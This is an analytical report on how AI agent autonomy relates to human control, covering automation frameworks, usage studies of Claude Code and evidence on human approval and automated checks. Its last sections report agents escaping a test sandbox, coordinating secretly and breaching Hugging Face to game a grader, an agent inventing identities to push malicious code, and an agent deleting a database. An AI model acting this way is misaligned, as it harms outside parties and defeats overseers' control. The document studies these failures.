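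However, the ten levels differ from one another in several ways. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice. If the person does nothing, the computer doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. None of the levels depends on whether the person can reverse an action. An agent that deletes a Railway storage volume and then reports it would be at level 7, but since Railway changed its API, the user has 48 hours to undo the deletion. An agent that asks before an irreversible deletion is at level 5, but a user in a hurry could easily have less control than the Railway user.

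*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the levels of automation but applied them separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, one server agent might read the logs and diagnose a fault by itself but leave the repair to an engineer. Another might wait for the engineer's diagnosis and then do the repair itself. Giving each agent a single level would hide this difference.

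Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that supports this. People shared a control task with a computer in various ways, and the effects depended on which function the computer took over. When the computer carried out the task, people recovered less well after the automation failed. An engineer could therefore choose every repair the agent makes and still lose some practical control, because she would be out of practice when the agent broke down.

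### Automation and control as separate axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that even the version with four functions treats full automation as the goal. He puts automation on one axis and human control on another, which gives four quadrants, and illustrates the quadrants with devices that deliver pain medication to hospital patients.

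| Automation | Human control | Pain-control device | His other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine | Clock, mousetrap, land mine |
| High | Low | A machine that sets doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors | Airbag, pacemaker |
| Low | High | A trigger that the patient squeezes for each dose | Bicycle, piano |
| High | High | A trigger, with software that adjusts doses to the patient and prevents overdoses | Elevator, phone camera |

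A drip bag of pain medication makes no decisions, and neither does the patient attached to it, so less automation doesn't always mean more human control. A second, more automated device makes many decisions but can't sense how much pain the patient feels. A third lets patients trigger a dose when they feel pain. Because they could overdose, it needs a lock, which typically blocks a new dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. A fourth also explains to patients why the limits matter, and staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of these devices, deal with failures and review the records.

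The last device has both more automation and more human control than the drip bag, so automation does not always reduce human control. The comparison with the simple trigger is less clear because it depends on whose control counts. Software now adjusts the patient's doses, while the control center gives the hospital's staff more say than before.

More user control is not always safer. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a restatement of Shneiderman's framework, lists both over-control and over-automation as dangers. For example, an aircraft interlock makes flying safer by preventing pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

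Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the automatic system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. By his account, its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. A page in the manual and an hour of training would have given the pilots more control while leaving the automation exactly as it was. (The system also relied on a single sensor, which better training would not have fixed.)

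He places devices on the axes by judgment and leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research. An elevator passenger chooses a floor, and the machine decides which car to send and when to open the doors. This counts as high human control only if choosing the floor is what matters.

"Control" can mean control over a decision or over a result, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. When a machine makes a decision instead of a person, the person has less control over decisions. But people can give up many decisions and gain better control over the result. A resident with a thermostat no longer decides when the heating switches on, but she gets the temperature she wants much more reliably than if she fed a stove by hand. Chin and colleagues' definition, the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, fits this second meaning. Control in this sense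 also requires the person to notice when the result is wrong. That is easy when a room is cold, but a user may not notice a security flaw in 2,000 lines of code that an agent wrote.

### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give agents and how they supervise them. Its data come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which customers use to run their own agents. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it can see only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. It sampled 998,481 of these calls at random. Because privacy limits prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the data by hand, Claude classified it, and the researchers checked the classifications against internal data where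 possible.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and the new users worked differently. The earlier rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that greater capability was not the only cause and that users' growing trust probably contributed.

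By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. On the ten-level scale, these users gave up control. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, and it advises against laws that would require approval for every action.

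The interruption figures are weaker evidence of good supervision than they seem. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting, so part of the rise may only mean that experienced users object at a different moment. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, who would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the date of publication. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

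Not every interruption catches a mistake. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. It judged that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and that Claude had been slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users missed. The study shows that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, but it can't show whether they keep as much control.

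Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. In about 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. These stops help only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, guessed instead of asking.

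Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at decisions instead of time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

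In this follow-up, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often, with hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in roughly 30% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. More autonomous work therefore went with better results for the person giving the instructions. However, the expertise rating depends partly on how precisely users direct Claude and what they ask it to check, so it partly measures control itself. Another comparison linked more autonomy to less control, as Claude took about 16 actions per turn where it had made most of the planning decisions and about eight where users had kept most of the execution decisions. Both patterns come from observing what people chose to do, so neither establishes a cause.

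### Tasks with high autonomy and low risk

In the February study, Claude also rated the individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Anthropic then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Some groups scored high on one measure and fairly low on the other.

| Task | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
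| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Under these ratings, sorting agents by autonomy alone would give the reminder service stricter rules than the agent that handles sodium. But the ratings don't show that autonomy is harmless. Anthropic's risk score reflects how bad the consequences could be if something goes wrong, which is the size of the loss in the expected-loss formula. The autonomy view is mainly about the other factors. People may also give agents more freedom in tasks where little can go wrong. A fair test would compare the number of harms from the same task at several levels of autonomy.

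The scores are rough, and Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparing actions. It cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions, including thefts of data, were security tests. Each score also covers a single call, so it can leave out a danger that comes from combining two harmless actions.

80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. These may be overestimates, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Human involvement was less common in more complex work, falling from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

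### Why there is no agreed measure of autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes probably the most widely cited measure in this area, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic quotes a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and in May 2026 METR's own chart showed 16 hours or more for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon measures what a model can do in a test without human help or real consequences. The length of a Claude Code turn measures how long people actually leave an agent running, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels describe the role an agent's designers gave the user.

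A system can rank near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another. For example, a very capable coding model might need approval before every command, while a simple program might use a small model to check a website every minute, all night.

| Measure | Capable coding model that always asks | Simple overnight checker |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | High | Low |
| Time it runs without a person | Low | High |
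| Autonomy by the user's role | Low | High |

Running time can be a misleading measure of autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If writing output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the fast mode would finish the same work in 18 minutes. The agent's autonomy, as measured by running time, would drop by 60%, even though it took the same actions with the same supervision.

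The difference in units also weakens Anthropic's suggestion that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Anthropic bases this partly on the gap between METR's five hours and the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is how long the task takes a human, and a model might finish a five-hour task in half an hour. Anthropic itself says the numbers are not directly comparable. Its other evidence is that from August to December 2025, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That supports the claim for Anthropic's engineers, who probably know the tool better than anyone.

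In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's impact and oversight by inspecting the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. But impact depends on what the agent can access, so their autonomy score includes part of what proponents of the context view call affordances. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about an agent but disagree about how autonomous it is, because only one of them counts affordances as part of autonomy.

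Others rate systems on several dimensions instead of giving them a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose 2025 framework Anthropic mentions, profile agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, use three dimensions. Decision authority concerns who makes the final decision, process autonomy how far the system runs without human intervention, and accountability who answers for the outcome. In their example, two versions of a bank's fraud-detection program can both run unattended, but one only flags suspicious payments for a person to review, while the other declines them. The versions have the same process autonomy but very different decision authority.

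A profile describes an agent better than a single level does, but it doesn't settle which of two agents a regulator should restrict if each is higher on a different dimension. Engin and Hand accept that regulators need categories and compare them to those based on body mass index, which combines height and weight and classes people as overweight above 25 and obese above 30. Doctors can check these thresholds against the health of millions of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of harms from AI agents, so for now any formula that combined the dimensions would rest mostly on judgment.

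### Control on paper

People who think autonomy and control trade off can accept all of this and still reply that the two are separate only in theory. Engin and Hand themselves write that their dimensions are separable in theory but often move together in practice. This happens because a person's speed and attention stay about the same while the machine does more and does it faster.

Financial trading is the standard example of systems acting too fast for people to control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes algorithms that could destabilize a market before anyone can react, which makes human authority over them meaningless. Suppose a program places 1,000 orders a second and a trader needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press a stop button. Even if the button works, the program will have placed 10,000 orders before she can stop it. A large volume of actions has a similar effect even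 when none is urgent. A reviewer who must approve 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each.

People can also lose control without any change to the software. Engin and Hand report that lenders introduced credit-scoring programs as decision support, but human reviewers increasingly deferred to the scores until, in practice, the programs were making the decisions. On the ten-level scale, such a program would still appear to be at level 4, with a person making each decision. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* observed that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Shneiderman agrees that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and that they lose skills they may need when the automation fails. He also accepts that airbags and pacemakers leave no time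 for human control.

Speed and volume can prevent people from controlling a system while it acts, but people can also exercise control before and afterwards. Engineers decide in advance when an airbag should inflate, and they test that decision thousands of times. A trading firm can limit what its program may buy. Shneiderman notes that high-frequency trading has caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers with adequate records of the trades can often repair the damage afterwards. However, people can prepare only for problems that somebody foresaw, and they can't repair harm that is irreversible.

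More autonomy therefore doesn't have to mean less human control, but it often does if nobody acts to prevent it. People lose control when a company makes an agent faster or gives it more work without changing its limits, records and undo functions. Engineers can make up for this, but that takes effort, while increasing autonomy can take almost none. For example, a Claude Code user can stop approving actions by changing a setting, whereas Railway made deletions through its API reversible only after a customer had lost a database.

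## Whether human approval makes an autonomous system safer

A Claude Code user who lets the agent act without approval gives it more autonomy, but loses protection only if the approval step was stopping harmful actions. Researchers can measure this fairly directly by asking people to approve harmful actions and counting how many they refuse.

### Why people supervise machines badly

Engineers often automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concluded that this monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than its operator, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If engineers chose the computer because human judgment wasn't good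 enough, the operator's judgment is a poor test of those decisions.

Bainbridge also cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Someone who approves a reliable agent's actions is in a similar position. If one in 10,000 of the server agent's actions is harmful and she approves 500 a day, she will see a harmful one about every 20 working days. Making her keep a log might not help, since Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

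When a machine hands control back, the operator may be out of practice and short of time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had flown mostly in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they steer. The plane stalled, and one of them raised its nose when he should have lowered it. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Bainbridge had suggested that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

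People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion and look less carefully for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured this effect in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

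The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the help of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. But another mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, found a similar effect. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers that readers detected fell from a median of 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. Readers may therefore make some errors before they reach any judgment, because they can't overrule a suggestion about a spot they haven't examined.

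Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people did better after researchers warned them about the bias, and making them responsible for accuracy also reduced it. Working in a crew made no difference, so a rule that requires two people to approve a change, like Amazon's for Kiro, may add less protection than it seems to.

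Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and an official who clicks "confirm" without reading can satisfy them. Others ask officials to use their discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that discretion often fails too. London police who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges do override algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but frequently to detain people the algorithm would have released. (There are exceptions, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many of an algorithm's errors.)

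Risk scores are predictions about people, and a judge often can't know at the time that a score is wrong. An engineer can usually find out what a coding agent's command would do before she approves it. People might therefore supervise coding agents better than they supervise risk scores.

### Blame without control

Green also thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Agency leaders choose the algorithm, but the official who signs each decision gets the blame. Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

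In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving.

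The driver did look away, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge said people cannot keep up, and her lapse was much easier to foresee than to prevent. A company that expects its approver to take the blame also has less reason to keep the brakes switched on, so adding a person could make a system more dangerous overall. Elish's cases don't show how often this happens. She also describes a case in which the press blamed the software rather than the technicians, after a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

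### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment on human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

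Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The check reads each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and six only by testers, so both blocked the same 137.

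| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either objection were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Their own record suggests that they would have refused 13.6% of them, or about 16. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so the commands that the check missed probably also tended to look harmless to people.

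For the server agent, with one harmful action a month at $50,000, an approver as good as these testers would leave an expected loss of about $43,200 a month. The check alone would leave about $5,500, and the two together about $5,200. Adding the approver to the check would save the company $285 a month and require 10,000 approvals, which take nearly 14 hours at five seconds each. If each harmful action cost $5 million, adding the approver would save $28,500 a month, and hiring him would make sense. These estimates assume that the approver stays as alert as the testers were on average, which is generous for someone facing 10,000 prompts.

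The testers became less alert as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. But fatigue cannot be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, and shorter sessions would have prevented only a small part of the failure, because even early in a session they approved about five out of six.

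The number of actions stopped also depends on who makes the final decision. In the table, an action is stopped if either the tester rejects it or the check flags it. If the check only raised an alarm and a person then decided, an action would be stopped only when the check flagged it and the person rejected it. This arrangement would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%, if the testers had made the same decisions. An alarm would presumably have made them more careful, and other evidence suggests by how much.

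In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and flagged the rest for people to approve or refuse. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. This group was no better at blocking them than the first, even though it had 10 prompts to review instead of 18.

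### Which decisions people review well

Yan's participants blocked about four times as large a share of the bad actions as Anthropic's testers did, but the two results measure different things. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, and a user may be happy to get something she didn't ask for. Of the 34 people in the group that decided on every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. They seem to have thought about what each action would mean for them. They also had only 18 prompts, all in ordinary language.

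Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejected only harmful commands would approve 99.9%. The rejection rate for plans shows that users read them, but it doesn't prove that they review them carefully for safety, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design.

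A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what she wants. To judge a command, she has to work out its effects from a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Yet most products ask people to approve single commands, often shown as one line of raw text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Whoever approves it approves everything inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show. The paper analyzes 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports fit both descriptions.)

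Approving a plan protects people only if something then prevents the agent from departing from it. The PocketOS agent improvised the database deletion partway through a routine task, so a founder who had read and approved a sensible plan would still have lost the database.

Programmers say they pay more attention to riskier permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, facing a three-hour deadline, described reading nothing. But 76.6% of survey respondents said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never grant it full administrative access.

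If people save their attention for serious requests, a few well-chosen approvals could work much better than hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic's experiment casts some doubt on this, because most of its testers approved a clearly dangerous command. However, Salerno and colleagues studied different people in a different setting, and relied on what those people said they do. Nobody has yet shown how well an engineer reviews one important command a week when she knows it is important.

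### Limits of the approval experiment

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to hope for this result. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer might check a command more carefully if it could erase her own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

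Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the 89% doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless work. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. According to Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

Commands that researchers chose because they were clearly dangerous are also easier to catch than commands that are merely too broad. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode that used an older model and deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed about four in five of the actions that went too far. The tasks were unusually hard, and Anthropic has since changed the check, but accidents often begin with vague instructions.

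Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, this difference could appear even if the two modes were equally safe. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and the system flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also choose their mode, and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

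An automated check may also share the agent's blind spots. According to Resilient Cyber, the earlier check ran on a Claude model, as the agent does. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and tool results from the check so the agent could not influence its decision through them. But if an agent mistakes a dangerous command for a harmless one, a similar model may well make the same mistake. The experiment could not detect this problem because people, rather than the agent, had chosen the dangerous commands.

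No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October, it nevertheless announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

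### What poor approval means for each view

Someone who defines risk by autonomy can accept these figures and draw the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. On this view, if people can't review everything an agent does, they should let it do less, and removing the approver only adds to the danger. Bainbridge took a similar position on processes that can fail within seconds, writing that engineers should not build them if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

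This reply is convincing when a single mistake could be catastrophic, since neither 13.6% nor 89% is good enough. For ordinary coding, it has to account for users turning off prompts that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that keeps the prompts to limit autonomy may end up with many sessions that neither a person nor a program reviews.

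The findings are also evidence against measures of autonomy that treat approval as human involvement. If a click counts as stepping in under Osogami's limit on consecutive actions, a tired user who catches one in 20 dangerous commands still resets the count with every approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale has the same weakness. To be a safety measure, either scheme would have to test whether the approver stops anything.

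People who define risk by alignment and oversight can mostly welcome this result, since oversight can come from tools as well as from people. The automated check missed close to the one harmful action in ten assumed in the earlier examples, while the testers missed nearly eight times as many. But these people worry most about an agent with a hidden aim, and Anthropic didn't test one. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. The user then has to judge the cases that the software couldn't resolve, possibly after hours of not paying attention. Bainbridge described the same pattern in 1983, when designers left operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

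Willison therefore wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which fits the context view. Fatigue doesn't affect such a limit, which works the same way on the ten-thousandth action as on the first. But someone has to set it, and Yan's third group shows how reluctant people are to do so. Before the day began, these participants wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups, yet felt just as much in control.

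Their "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to decide again, so firm limits did work when people set them. A company's engineers can set such limits once for all its users, but maintaining them takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

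## What incidents and tests show about the causes of harm

Anthropic could attribute the gap between its testers and its automated check to the reviewer because both judged the same commands. Finding out how much autonomy, alignment, oversight or deployment context contributes to harm requires a similar comparison, in which researchers change one factor, hold the others constant, and see whether the amount of harm changes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference.

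An incident seldom allows such a comparison because it happens once, with one model in one setting. Nobody knows what a different model would have done with the token at PocketOS. Comparing two incidents doesn't help much, since they usually differ in many ways. In a test, researchers can give several models the same task, or run one model under several conditions, as many times as their resources allow.

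Even a perfect comparison can't always show how much each cause contributed to the harm. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two models on its servers, each with wide and with narrow permissions, and runs 1,000 jobs in each combination.

| | Wide permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 20 databases lost | None lost |
| Careful model | None lost | None lost |

Changing either the model or the permissions alone prevents all 20 losses, so the harm can't be divided into a percentage due to each. Investigators can still ask how often changing one factor would have been enough in practice, and how hard the change would have been.

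### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the breach separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

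About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. These shares don't show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because they also depend on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software, but many of the tasks could not be solved that way. The agents found another way to produce the answers, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer reached without the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search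 for solutions as a motive, but in both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

OpenAI calls this misaligned behavior in a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. The explanation partly supports each view of risk because it includes misalignment, autonomy (long persistence), and deployment context (the tasks and messages).

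OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the board as they did more reasoning, which supports the autonomy view. Some had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, so shorter runs would probably have meant fewer participants. But a limit on each agent, such as Osogami's limit on consecutive actions, might not have ended the project, because the work outlasted the agent that began it. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

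The agents had clear instructions, which is what matters for the alignment view. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought helping the group would be useful. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

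Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that oversight failed even though staff had warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It says its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

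That is plausible, but OpenAI says so in hindsight, knowing what to look for. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June people received one and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Supporters of the context view can point to the impossible tasks and the weak isolation. OpenAI's repairs in early July also provide a rough before-and-after comparison. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, through a weakness OpenAI hadn't known about. Closing one gap was not enough, and OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that one failure doesn't let agents out.

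The outside investigators could not test most of these explanations. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. By agreement, they did not examine how training had produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the claims about both come from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze records too long for people to read, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, which would let them test explanations by changing one factor at a time.

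### Other breaches

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

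AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet, because it was not clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI's general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards.

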